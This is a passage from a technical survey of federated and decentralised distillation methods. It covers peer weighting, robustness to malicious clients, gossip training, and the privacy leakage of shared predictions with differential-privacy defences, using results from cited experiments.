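| Selective-FD | CIFAR-10 | Two classes each | 84.3 | 85.4 |
| Selective-FD | CIFAR-10 | Similar | 86.3 | 86.1 |

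Weighting peers unequally helps most when participants lack many of the classes or when some have bad labels. When their data are similar, equal weights do as well or slightly better. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy on the same public images that participants used for the exchange, and excluded the two participants that had wrong labels from the average.

Selective-FD's 65-point gain comes from an artificial case. A network trained on only one class gives the same answer for every image, so its predictions contain almost no information. The filter does most of the classifying by picking out the images that belong to that class, for which the constant answer is correct.

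The number of classes per participant also doesn't reliably predict how badly equal weights will do. When each participant had two CIFAR-10 classes, equal weights reached 84.3% in Shao and colleagues' tests but only 21.7% in Kovalchuk and colleagues'. The studies differed in the number of participants and in other ways, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

### Gating a shared model

The tests in the table measure accuracy across all classes, but a hospital might care only about its own patients. *FedeKD* (Nguyen, Wang and Ku, 2026) measures the change from each participant's local-only baseline on that participant's own kind of data. As in ProxyFL, each participant has a private model and a small proxy. A server averages the proxies' parameters, and the private model then learns from the averaged proxy on private inputs. The method therefore can't weight individual peers, but it can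 vary how much the private model relies on the averaged proxy for each input.

It does this with an *energy score*, which measures disagreement between the private model's prediction $p$ and the proxy's prediction $q$:

$$E(x) = \frac{\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]}{H(p)+H(q)}.$$

Dividing by the entropies makes confident disagreement count for more. Suppose there are two classes, and the models predict (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) for one image, and (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) for another. The divergence is about 8 times larger for the first image, but the energy is 24 times larger.

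The participant subtracts the average energy of the mini-batch and divides by the standard deviation to get $\tilde E$. It then multiplies the distillation loss for each input by

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\beta\tilde E(x))}.$$

With $\beta=1$, an input whose score is one standard deviation above the average has a weight of 0.27, and one whose score is one standard deviation below has a weight of 0.73. Because the scores are relative, a proxy that is wrong about every image in a batch still keeps roughly half its influence. The gate also doesn't identify which model is wrong, so it weakens the proxy's influence when the proxy could correct a confident mistake.

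Nguyen and colleagues tested six participants on four image-classification datasets at a concentration of 0.1. Without the gate, learning from the proxy lowered average accuracy by 2.9 to 6.4 points compared with training alone. With the gate, it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.8 points. A gate based only on the entropy of predictions, a measure of confidence, also helped, but on Fashion-MNIST accuracy still fell by 2.0 points, compared with 0.7 for the full energy score.

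The gate's protection is valuable, but it didn't make collaboration worthwhile for the average participant in these tests. Across the four datasets and three levels of heterogeneity, average accuracy exceeded the local-only baseline in only one of twelve settings, by 0.3 points. On two regression tasks with retinal images, average error fell in five of six settings, but by less than the variation between runs. Training lasted only five rounds, and a longer exchange might give different results.

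### Faulty and malicious participants

Some participants may send bad predictions, either deliberately or because of a software fault. Researchers call both kinds *Byzantine*. In ordinary parameter averaging, a single Byzantine participant can move the average to any value by sending a large enough update.

Probabilities limit the damage. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, write the equal average as

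$$\bar p = (1-\alpha)\,\bar p_{\text{honest}} + \alpha\,\bar p_{\text{bad}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of Byzantine participants. The average therefore moves away from the honest one by $\alpha\|\bar p_{\text{bad}}-\bar p_{\text{honest}}\|$. Two probability distributions are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, which happens when each is certain of a different class, so the shift can't exceed $\sqrt2\,\alpha$. One bad participant among 20 can move the average by at most 0.07. The error in the gradient is at most $\sqrt2\,C\alpha$, where $C$ depends on the network and the input but not on the predictions.

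This guarantee holds only when probabilities are averaged with equal weights. FedMD averages logits, which have no upper limit, so a single participant could dominate the average. Unequal weights can also weaken the guarantee. Under confidence weighting, a peer can gain influence by reporting high-confidence predictions, and CRAD relies on each participant's self-reported counts and accuracies.

*Robust averaging* tries to leave out bad predictions. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) applies it to soft predictions on a public dataset. If several participants want to shift the average without standing out individually, they have to push in a similar direction, which increases the spread of the predictions along it. For each public input, Cronus finds the direction in which the predictions vary most and removes the quarter that are most extreme along it. It then recalculates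 the direction, removes more predictions until half remain, and averages those.

Short lists of probabilities suit this approach better than long lists of parameters. For several robust averages of parameters, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of values. The square root is over 3,000 for a network with 11 million parameters and about 3 for ten class probabilities. Cronus's error bound doesn't depend on the number of values. Chang and colleagues report that, on four datasets, no attack they tried reduced Cronus's accuracy by more than about two points.

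Cronus held up less well when Roux and colleagues later tested it against attacks designed specifically for shared predictions. They also tested the *geometric median*, the prediction with the smallest total distance to all the participants' predictions, and their own defence, ExpGuard. ExpGuard scores how far each participant's predictions lie from the others' across the whole public dataset. After every round, it multiplies that participant's weight by $\exp(-\text{score})$, so a participant that repeatedly stands out soon loses nearly all its influence.

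The table shows accuracy on CINIC-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when nine of 20 participants were malicious. With no malicious participants, accuracy was 80.2%.

| How the server combines predictions | Random wrong answers | Worse of two targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 76.9 | 45.9 |
| Geometric median | 79.3 | 71.2 |
| Cronus | 76.6 | 65.9 |
| ExpGuard | 78.8 | 77.4 |

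Random errors did little harm to the equal average, since they partly cancel out. Parameter averaging, by contrast, failed when only a tenth of the participants sent random noise. Coordinated, deliberately misleading predictions harmed the equal average far more than random errors did, and the defences greatly reduced that harm.

Attackers can also disguise their predictions by keeping them within the range of the honest ones. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 66.8% without attackers, this reduced ExpGuard's accuracy to 46.4% in the worst case, compared with 57.2% for undisguised attacks. Plain averaging did slightly better than ExpGuard against disguised attacks. Participants rarely know which kind of attack to expect, so Roux and colleagues recommend judging a defence by its worst result.

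In all of Roux and colleagues' experiments, participants had similar data, which makes bad predictions easier to spot. When data differ, an honest expert's predictions can look just like an attacker's. In the example of ten hospitals, the equal average gave tuberculosis a probability of 22%. The geometric median would give it only 5%, the same as the eight hospitals that had never treated it, because the median equals any prediction shared by more than half the participants. A defence against malicious hospitals would therefore ignore the only two that recognised the disease.

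## Running the exchange without a central server

Many of the methods described so far need a server to collect and combine the participants' predictions. If the server fails, the exchange stops, and hospitals may not agree on who should run it. DFML replaces the permanent server with a temporary aggregator in each round. Other methods have no aggregator, and each participant communicates with only a few others, so what one hospital knows about tuberculosis may have to pass through several networks before it reaches another hospital.

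### How predictions spread

A *communication graph* shows which participants can contact each other. Suppose three hospitals form a line, so that the first and third can each contact only the middle one. On a public X-ray, their networks give tuberculosis probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. In each round, every hospital replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' estimates. The middle hospital weights all three estimates equally. The other two give two thirds of the weight to their own estimate and one third to the middle hospital's.

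| Round | First hospital | Middle hospital | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.433 |
| 3 | 0.211 | 0.300 | 0.389 |
| After many | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The third hospital's prediction takes two rounds to affect the first hospital's. Eventually all three hold the plain average, 0.3, which is what a server would have calculated. This average weights the hospitals equally, so it is a poor estimate if only the third has ever treated tuberculosis.

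Bistritz, Mann and Bambos (2020), in *Distributed Distillation for On-Device Learning*, built a training method on this kind of averaging. For each input in an unlabelled public dataset, participant $k$ keeps a running estimate $e_k(x)$ of the whole group's prediction. At every step it sends its estimates for a small batch of inputs to its neighbours, receives theirs, and updates its own:

$$e_k(x) \leftarrow \sum_l w_{kl}\,e_l(x) - 2\beta\eta\,\big(e_k(x)-p_k(x)\big).$$

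The sum is the weighted average from the example. The last term moves the estimate slightly towards the participant's own current prediction $p_k(x)$, with a strength set by $\beta$ and the step size $\eta$. Meanwhile, the participant trains its network on its private labels and on its running estimates. The weights each participant gives must add up to 1, and so must the weights it receives, so that all participants count equally in the final average.

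Bistritz and colleagues prove that the gradient of each participant's loss goes to zero if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate and every participant's messages can reach all the others. Each participant's loss includes the distance between its predictions and everyone else's, even those of participants it never contacts directly. They conclude that each device absorbs all the knowledge in the network about the public inputs. This goes further than the proof, because training can reach a zero gradient with a poor model.

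With 16 devices that had at most three neighbours each, the method reached 95.8% on MNIST with 46 times less traffic than averaging parameters between neighbours. The devices had random shares of the same digits, so their data were very similar. In a second test, on CIFAR-10, eight devices were split between two or four architectures. Distillation beat parameter averaging, mainly because parameter averaging could combine only devices with the same architecture. In a third test, distillation's accuracy was eight points below that of parameter averaging.

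### Learning from a peer's peers

Relaying running estimates requires every participant to work through the same public inputs in the same order. If participants send only their own predictions, a network has to learn something before it can pass it on, and learning about other participants' classes can make it worse at its own. Zhmoginov, Sandler and colleagues, in *Decentralized Learning with Multi-Headed Distillation* (2023), separate the two jobs. A network's *head* is the final layer, which turns features into class scores. They give each network several heads that share the same features:

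- The main head learns from the participant's private labels.
- The first auxiliary head learns from the main heads of its peers, on unlabelled public images.
- The second auxiliary head learns from first auxiliary heads, the third from second ones, and so on.

Each successive auxiliary head therefore learns from networks one step further away in the graph. For each image, it learns from the most confident prediction available. The networks also learn to match one another's features.

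The main experiments divided ImageNet among eight participants. In the skewed version, each had 250 randomly chosen main classes and only a few images of most other classes. The table shows percentage accuracy on all 1,000 classes.

| Training | Same class mix | Skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 46.3 | 25.1 |
| Multi-headed distillation | 59.9 | 54.5 |
| Three times as long, with all images also used as public data | 68.6 | 63.4 |
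| Parameter averaging every 200 steps | 70.5 | 68.0 |

Zhmoginov and colleagues acknowledge that the third row is optimistic, because participants don't normally have each other's private images as public data. On skewed data, the last auxiliary head was best across all classes, while the main head was best on the participant's own mix of classes, at about 72%. A hospital could use the main head for its usual patients and the last auxiliary head for unusual ones.

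Choosing the most confident teacher instead of a random one also raised accuracy on the skewed data from 49.0% to 54.5%. Confidence was a much worse guide in Shao and colleagues' tests, where each participant had only one class. It may have worked better here because most participants had seen at least a few images of each class.

The researchers tested whether knowledge can pass through intermediaries by arranging four participants either in a ring or in two separate pairs. Accuracy across all classes was clearly higher in the ring. The second and third auxiliary heads did well on data from the teacher's teacher, and the third also improved on data from one step further. The main heads showed no such effect.

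Strong and weak networks both gained from learning together. One ResNet-34 reached 39.4% accuracy when trained alone and 68.6% when trained with three smaller ResNet-18s. Replacing a fourth ResNet-18 with the ResNet-34 raised the average accuracy of the other three from 66.2% to 66.7%.

Each participant learned from old copies of its peers' models, which it kept in a pool of usually eight checkpoints. Every 200 steps, it replaced a random checkpoint with a new one, so a checkpoint stayed in use for 1,600 steps on average. Using old checkpoints is consistent with Anil and colleagues' finding that codistillation still works with old predictions.

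The researchers used checkpoints to simplify the simulation. In a real exchange, participants would send predictions, and the researchers estimate that doing so for 50,000 steps would take no more traffic than one round of parameter averaging. But this estimate leaves out the features, which were also needed for the best results. A ResNet-34 produces 512 feature values per image, so a batch of 512 images adds about 260,000 numbers per step. Over the whole run, sending these features would take roughly as much traffic as averaging parameters every 200 steps.

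### Random pairs

In gossip, participants don't all need to act at the same time. Fang and colleagues, in September 2026, analysed a version in which a random link in the graph becomes active at each moment. The two participants it connects exchange soft predictions on a batch of public inputs. Each then takes one training step on the same loss as in one-way distillation, with its partner as the teacher, and with weight $\alpha$ on agreement and $1-\alpha$ on the labels. The predictions can come from a participant's current model or from a running average of its recent parameters, which lags behind the current model.

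Theories of decentralised training usually track how far apart the participants' parameters are. That is impossible when the networks have different architectures, so the researchers track the distance between predictions instead. With $N$ participants and average prediction $\bar p$, the disagreement is

$$\Psi = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \|p_i-\bar p\|^2,$$

averaged over the public inputs. For the two hospitals' pneumonia image, it is 0.023.

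The distillation loss pulls each network's logits towards its partner's in proportion to the gap between their predictions. Averaged over all possible pairs, one exchange multiplies a weighted form of the disagreement by at most $1-r\eta$, before adding the effects of labels and noise. The rate is

$$r = \frac{\alpha\,p_{\min}\,\lambda_2}{2M|E|}.$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the probability that any network gives any class, $M$ is larger when the networks' predictions are harder to change, and $|E|$ is the number of links. The *algebraic connectivity* $\lambda_2$ measures how well connected the graph is. Twenty participants in a ring have 20 links and a $\lambda_2$ of 0.098. If all 20 can contact one another, there are 190 links and $\lambda_2$ is 20, so the guaranteed rate per exchange is more than 20 times faster than in the ring. Because the proof has to cover the worst case,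 $p_{\min}$ was only about 0.0007 in the experiments, which makes the guaranteed rate very slow.

The labels meanwhile pull participants with different data apart. Combining the two effects, Fang and colleagues prove that after $R$ exchanges

$$\frac1R\sum_{t=0}^{R-1}\Big[\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(\bar p^{\,t})\|^2 + c\,\Psi_t\Big] \le \frac{C_0}{\eta R} + C_1\eta + C_2B^2 + C_3\zeta^2.$$

$F$ is the participants' average label loss. The left side is small when the average prediction has settled and the participants agree. On the right, only the first term disappears with more exchanges. The second comes from the randomness of training and shrinks with the step size, but smaller steps also make the first term fall more slowly. Neither more exchanges nor smaller steps remove the last two terms. $B^2$ measures how far the best joint prediction lies from anything the individual networks can represent,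 and $\zeta^2$ measures data heterogeneity through the differences between the participants' label gradients.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Every participant can reach every other through the graph, directly or indirectly.
- A small change in a network's parameters changes its predictions in a nearly fixed, predictable way. This is approximately true of very wide networks trained with small steps, but ordinary networks change more as they learn.
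- Each network is flexible enough to make most of the changes that its labels and peers call for.
- The pull towards agreement is strong enough relative to the pull of the different labels. Small steps don't guarantee this.
- Predictions are out of date by only a limited amount. The error this causes grows with the square of the delay and the square of the step size.

Fang and colleagues tested the theory's predictions but did not measure whether their networks satisfied its second and third assumptions.

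### Agreement without a gain

Two peers are enough to show why data heterogeneity leaves a permanent error. Each peer has a single adjustable number. Peer 1's label loss is $\tfrac12(x_1+1)^2$, which is lowest at −1, and peer 2's is $\tfrac12(x_2-1)^2$, which is lowest at +1. Each gives equal weight to its own loss and to agreement, $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$. Peer 1 stops moving when

$$\tfrac12(x_1+1)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)=0.$$

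By symmetry $x_2=-x_1$, so $3x_1+1=0$ and $x_1=-1/3$. Peer 2 settles at +1/3.

The step size multiplies the whole gradient, so it has no effect on where the gradient is zero. Each peer's distance from its final position shrinks by 15% per step with a step size of 0.1 and by 1.5% with 0.01, but the final position is the same. A larger weight on agreement does move the final positions, to about −0.05 and +0.05 at $\alpha=0.9$.

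Disagreement has fallen from 1 to 1/9, but each peer is now two thirds of a unit from its own optimum, which it would have reached exactly by training alone. Neither peer has reached the joint optimum at 0.

The example assumes that each peer can find its optimum exactly from its data, but with little data it might not. Suppose peer 1 estimates its optimum as $a_1$ and peer 2 estimates its own as $a_2$, with independent random errors of variance $v$. Peer 1 then settles at $(2a_1+a_2)/3$, with an expected squared error of $4/9+5v/9$, compared with $v$ for training alone. It gains only if $v$ is above 1, which means its typical error when training alone is more than half the distance between the two true optima. A hospital with few images could therefore gain from a peer that would worsen the model of a hospital with many images.

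Fang and colleagues tested the theory with 20 participants on CIFAR-10, with class shares drawn at a concentration of 0.3. One group used identical ResNets, two used ResNets of different widths, and one mixed three network families. Participants trained alone for 1,500 steps before the exchange began. Over at least 70,000 exchanges, disagreement fell by a factor of 40 to 61 in all eight main runs. In four comparison runs without exchange, it stayed between 0.0136 and 0.0151, 36 to 48 times the final value in the matching runs with exchange.

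Despite this large reduction in disagreement, the average prediction of all 20 networks was less accurate in all four comparisons than when the networks had trained in isolation. Averaging helps most when networks make different mistakes, so this doesn't prove that individual networks got worse. The paper doesn't compare participants' accuracy on their own kind of data, so it can't show which of them gained.

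The step-size results broadly fit the theory. For the three groups of ResNets, the estimated remaining disagreement was about 0.0012 at a step size of 0.0125, 0.0004 at 0.05, and slightly higher at 0.1. The smallest steps hadn't had enough time to work. The researchers measured disagreement on the same 2,000 test images for which the participants exchanged predictions, so agreement on new images could be weaker. All the runs used current models, so they don't test the effect of old predictions.

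### Choosing which peers to ask

If participants' optima differ, choosing the right partners may matter more than mixing quickly. SPADE-KD, from October 2026, uses its utility score to choose partners as well as to weight the distillation loss. An equally good peer scores 1/2, and one with twice the participant's loss scores 1/(1+2), or 1/3. A bad peer therefore has less influence, but always some. The method averages the weighted losses without rescaling the scores to add up to 1, so several bad peers can together outweigh a good one. For example, nine peers with nine times the participant's loss score 0.1 each, or 0.9 in total, compared with 0.5 for one equally good peer.

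The score has even less effect early in training. The weight on a peer with score $\gamma$ is $\rho+(1-\rho)\gamma$, where $\rho$ is the size of the participant's recent gradients relative to the largest so far. At $\rho=0.5$, the peer with twice the loss has a weight of 2/3. Kuttivelil and Obraczka argue that being selective too early would stop participants from building up general knowledge.

A participant chooses partners by remembering each peer's most recent score and giving unfamiliar peers a score of 0.5. In the experiments, it asked the peers with the highest scores for their models. Scores fell over time as participants' models improved on their own data. Once the familiar peers' scores drop below 0.5, the participant tries new ones. It corrects a score that has become too high the next time it contacts that peer, but a score that has become too low can persist because the participant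 has little reason to ask that peer again.

The researchers tested SPADE-KD on three tasks, with networks of three or four sizes in each:

- FEMNIST has handwritten digits, with one writer and about 53 images per participant.
- The MNIST task gives each participant about 600 images but swaps some labels, so that the same digit can have different labels in different places.
- SpeechCommands has short spoken words, with one speaker and about 25 recordings per participant.

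The table compares plain distillation, in which participants ignore the scores, with distillation that uses the scores in either way or both ways. It shows the final loss, including the 10th and 90th percentiles across participants. Lower is better.

| Task | Participants | Plain distillation | Weighting only | Selection only | SPADE-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Mean | 0.620 | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.548 |
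| | 10th percentile | 0.346 | 0.300 | 0.314 | 0.276 |
| | 90th percentile | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.890 | 0.894 |
| MNIST, swapped labels | Mean | 0.432 | 0.399 | 0.344 | 0.333 |
| | 10th percentile | 0.224 | 0.204 | 0.185 | 0.168 |
| | 90th percentile | 0.691 | 0.655 | 0.527 | 0.524 |
| SpeechCommands | Mean | 1.095 | 1.075 | 1.086 | 1.073 |
| | 10th percentile | 0.393 | 0.352 | 0.383 | 0.349 |
| | 90th percentile | 1.804 | 1.826 | 1.821 | 1.831 |

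Selection helped most when labels conflicted, which makes sense because weighting only reduces the influence of a peer with incompatible labels, while selection can avoid that peer. Accuracy improved less than loss. Mean accuracy rose from 84.4% to 85.2% on FEMNIST, from 88.1% to 89.9% on MNIST, and from 66.3% to 66.4% on SpeechCommands.

On SpeechCommands, participants that were already doing well improved, while the 90th-percentile loss rose slightly. Kuttivelil and Obraczka attribute this to noise from very small datasets. The score may also contribute, because the algorithm calculates it on the participant's own training examples. A participant whose network has memorised its 25 recordings gives every peer a low score when it most needs their help.

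SPADE-KD usually does better than indiscriminate distillation, but neither the paper nor its appendix includes a local-only baseline, so the results can't show whether any participant did better than it would have alone. The omission matters most on the MNIST task, where learning from peers with swapped labels could easily do harm. The appendix adds a comparison with FedKD, which had a mean loss of 0.708 on FEMNIST, but FedKD's shared model had to be the smallest of the architectures.

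### Gossip between hospitals

A medical application does include that baseline. Chen and Yuan (2025), in *Decentralized Personalization for Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Gossip Contrastive Mutual Learning*, trained networks to outline tumours or organs in three-dimensional scans. In each round, the hospitals form random pairs and one hospital in each pair sends its whole model to the other. The receiver trains both models on its own scans, in three ways that go beyond ordinary mutual learning:

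1. At each point in a scan, a model moves towards the other's prediction if that prediction is correct and away from it if it is wrong.
2. This comparison counts only in the true target region and wherever the learning model predicts the target. Otherwise, the large and easy background would dominate it.
3. After training, the receiver merges the two models by taking a weighted average of their parameters.

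The published formula for the merger gives more weight to the model with the higher validation loss, presumably by mistake. Merging also requires the models to have identical architectures, so this version loses one of the main advantages of distillation.

The table shows the average Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines and has a maximum of 100.

| Task | Hospitals | Alone | Parameter averaging | Gossip method | Pooled |
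|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 8 | 88.65 | 91.62 | 91.87 | 92.55 |
| Head and neck tumours | 4 | 74.93 | 76.89 | 78.78 | 78.52 |
| Pancreas | 5 | 78.54 | 81.18 | 83.27 | 83.32 |

Sixteen of the 17 hospitals scored better on their own test scans than when they trained alone. Small hospitals generally gained most. The score of one with 17 pancreas patients rose from 55.99 to 81.92, while the two with more than 150 gained 2.4 and 4.3 points. The small hospitals' scores are unreliable, though, because some had only three test patients.

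The exception was a brain-tumour hospital whose score fell from 95.32 to 94.85. When Chen and Yuan repeated the experiment with ten different random pairings, that hospital averaged 95.54, so the drop was probably due to chance. The order of exchanges mattered more for a hospital with 14 patients, whose score ranged from 80.15 to 89.87. The average over all eight hospitals varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

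Another test on the brain tumours added the parts of the method one at a time. The last column compares each hospital's score with its score when it trained alone.

| Method | Average Dice score | Hospitals worse off than alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual learning | 87.36 | 5 of 8 |
| Also moving away from wrong predictions | 89.62 | 2 of 8 |
| Also focusing on the tumour | 89.73 | 3 of 8 |
| Also merging the models | 91.87 | 1 of 8 |
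| Merging without mutual learning | 88.74 | 3 of 8 |

Ordinary mutual learning worsened results at most hospitals and lowered the average below the local-only baseline of 88.65. Using the labels to decide when to follow a peer raised the average to about one point above that baseline. Merging models added another two points, but hospitals whose models had different architectures couldn't do this.

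With four pairs per round, the eight hospitals used a quarter of the traffic of parameter averaging with a server, but training took 49% longer. Chen and Yuan simulated all the hospitals on one workstation. In principle, random pairing lets the exchange continue when a hospital goes offline, but they did not test hospitals dropping out or joining late.

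## What shared predictions reveal about private data and how to limit it

Hospitals would exchange predictions instead of X-rays mainly to protect their patients. Descriptions of these methods often run together three claims about privacy:

- The raw data stay with the participant.
- Predictions reveal less about the data than gradients or parameters do.
- A proof limits what anyone can learn about a single record.

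In FedMD and most similar methods, the raw data stay local, but others may still infer private information from the predictions participants share. Experiments mostly show that predictions leak less than gradients or parameters, although even a smaller leak can seriously harm a patient. Privacy guarantees have been proven only for methods that add carefully measured randomness, which plain FedMD does not do.

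### What a server can infer

The usual attacker in this research is an "honest-but-curious" server, whose operator runs the exchange correctly but studies the predictions that arrive. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, explain that attackers in federated learning are mainly insiders, either the server or other participants. Insiders can watch a model change over many rounds, while outsiders see only the finished version.

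Predictions can reveal how common each class is in a participant's data, because a network tends to give extra probability to classes it has seen often. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 images in which cats and trucks were overrepresented. On pictures of horses, it gave "horse" an average probability of 57%, "cat" 22% and "truck" 7%. The small probabilities help a peer learn which classes look alike, but they also carry information about the teacher's data. A server could estimate a hospital's mix of diseases, for example, by averaging the hospital's predictions over varied public X-rays.

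The researchers simulated ten participants using FedMD, DS-FL or Cronus. The server could not see their parameters, but it chose the public inputs and could balance them across classes. When participants had very uneven CIFAR-10 data, the server's estimates of their class shares were off by 3 to 4 percentage points per class, compared with 15 for random guesses. When the shares were nearly equal, the error was 1 point, compared with 5 for random guesses. The second comparison overstates the attack's advantage, since guessing equal shares would be off by only about 2.4 points.

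A more personal leak is *membership inference*, working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Bai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts cancer. Someone who learns that a patient's record helped train it may conclude that the patient has cancer. That conclusion is much weaker if the hospital also trained the model on healthy people, and the attacker must already have a copy of the record.

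Membership inference works because networks are often unusually confident about examples they trained on. To test whether a participant trained on a record, the server adds the record to the public inputs and compares the participant's prediction with those of networks that probably never trained on it. These networks can be other participants' or copies that the server distils from the participant's own predictions. The table shows the percentage of training records that the server identified using distilled copies, while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. Random guessing would identify 1% of training records.

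| Private data | Public data | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nearly even classes | CIFAR-10 | 20.9 | 35.8 | 32.7 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven classes | CIFAR-10 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, nearly even classes | CIFAR-100 | 11.2 | 34.6 | 28.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, nearly even classes | Fashion-MNIST | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Shopping records, nearly even classes | Shopping records | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

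The risk was large on CIFAR-10, even when the public images came from a different dataset, but small on Fashion-MNIST. It also depends on what share of the tested records were in the training data. In the worst case in the table, about 97% of the server's identifications of training records would be correct if half of the tested records were in the training data, but only about 27% would be if one in a hundred were.

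Training longer on private data between exchanges made the leak worse. In one DS-FL test, the server identified 8.1% of the training records when participants made two passes over their data per round, and 15.4% when they made six. Participants can try to protect themselves by withholding predictions on public inputs that match their own records, but the server still identified more than 4% of the records from predictions on other inputs.

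A server can also use the predictions to copy a participant's model, since distillation is a way of copying what a model does. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works even when the public data are unrelated to the private data and the server doesn't know the model's architecture. The copy could help with attacks that require access to a model. Wan and colleagues propose altering the logits in the direction that most hinders copying for the least loss of accuracy.

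### Recovering images

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Breaching FedMD*, tested whether a server could recover participants' pictures. They used three sets of face photographs, with each person as a class and 200 people in each set as targets. Participants held clear adult photographs of the targets. The server had public photographs of other people, as well as pictures of the targets that were blurred, showed them wearing masks, or were taken in their youth.

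The server trained a network on public photographs to turn predictions into pictures, then used it to produce a face for each target. The researchers counted a picture as a success if it resembled the average of the target's private photographs more than anyone else's average or any public average. The table shows the percentage of successes.

| Photographs | Public pictures of targets | FedMD, 1 participant | FedMD, 10 | DS-FL, 1 participant | DS-FL, 10 |
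|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Blurred | 94.0 | 74.5 | 91.5 | 62.5 |
| LAG | Taken in youth | 60.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 | 15.0 |
| LFW | Wearing masks | 99.5 | 79.0 | 99.5 | 15.5 |

Each recovered picture represents a class as a whole and does not reproduce any single photograph. In face recognition, each class is a person, so the picture shows that person's face. In the hospitals' task, each class is a disease, and a typical picture of pneumonia would reveal little about any patient.

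The server also started with a lot of information. Takahashi and colleagues used image-editing networks on the public pictures to remove the masks, sharpen the blurred faces and age the young ones. On average, the edited pictures resembled the private photographs more closely than the recovered pictures did. On LFW, for example, they scored 0.92 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, while the recovered pictures scored 0.48 in the tests above. The predictions still added information, since in FedMD with ten participants the server succeeded for 66% to 77% of targets even without the edited pictures. The participants' networks had only one convolutional layer and one linear layer, so the results may not carry over to deeper networks.

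### Comparing predictions with gradients

Takahashi and colleagues attacked parameter averaging with ten participants, using gradients instead of predictions. They succeeded for 95% of targets on FaceScrub, 98.5% on LAG and 85.5% on LFW, compared with 70%, 65.5% and 76.5% for FedMD without the edited pictures. However, the gradient attack required the server to know how many classes each participant had.

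They also prove that the gradient for an input contains at least as much information about that input as the model's output does, because the last layer's gradient reveals the features entering that layer, and these features determine the output. But the proof compares a gradient and a prediction for the same input. In FedMD, gradients would come from private images and predictions come from public ones, so the proof doesn't directly show which is safer to share.

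*Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* also concludes that sharing predictions leaks less than sharing parameter updates, partly by comparing attacks across published studies. In one study, a server that saw parameter updates correctly judged whether an example was in the training data 92% of the time on CIFAR-100. In two others, participants who used shared predictions were right 67% and 75% of the time. The attackers and setups differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

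### Differential privacy

Each of these experiments tests particular attacks, and a better attack might reveal more. *Differential privacy* instead limits every possible attack. It requires a randomised procedure whose results would be almost as likely if one record were missing. If $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one record, a procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy when

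$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

for every set of possible results $S$. The *privacy budget* is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller value means stronger protection. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, apart from $\delta$. At $\varepsilon=15$, the factor is 3.3 million.

The definition directly limits membership inference. If an attacker wrongly flags 1% of records, the share of training records it can identify is at most $0.01\,e^{\varepsilon}+\delta$. With a negligible $\delta$, this is 1.1% at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 2.7% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 20% at $\varepsilon=3$. At $\varepsilon=5$, the guarantee would allow an attacker to identify more than 99% of the training records.

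The value of $\delta$ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a hospital with 300 patients could publish one patient's complete file, chosen at random, and still satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/300$.

A privacy guarantee also depends on the unit it protects. The methods below protect single records. If a patient has ten X-rays, the patient's privacy budget is ten times that of one image. A hospital's mix of diseases is not guaranteed to stay hidden under record-level protection, because removing one patient hardly changes it. A stronger guarantee hides whether a whole hospital took part.

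Privacy losses add up across exchanges. Ten exchanges with a budget of 0.5 each have a total budget of 5 by simple addition. More careful accounting can give a lower total, but the total still grows with each exchange. This is a serious problem for FedMD, where one record can affect every prediction a participant sends. Sun and Lyu (2020), in *Federated Model Distillation with Noise-Free Differential Privacy*, considered 20 rounds with 5,000 public inputs each, or 100,000 predictions. Adding enough noise to each prediction to keep the total budget small reduced accuracy to nearly the level of random guessing.

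Participants can avoid this by adding the randomness earlier. Once a model satisfies differential privacy, sharing any number of its predictions doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as the participant doesn't use the private data again.

### Training on a random sample

FedMD-NFDP, Sun and Lyu's method, adds no noise. Each participant draws $k$ of its $n$ records at random before training, allowing repeats, and never uses the rest. Sun and Lyu prove that this satisfies differential privacy with

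$$\varepsilon = k\ln\frac{n+1}{n}, \qquad \delta = 1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^k.$$

The experiment had ten participants, each holding 300 images from six CIFAR-100 classes. The values of $\varepsilon$ in the table follow from the formula. The published values are smaller by a factor of 2.3, apparently because the researchers used base-10 logarithms.

| Draws | $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Accuracy (%) |
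|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 81.6 |
| 120 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 83.6 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 87.4 |
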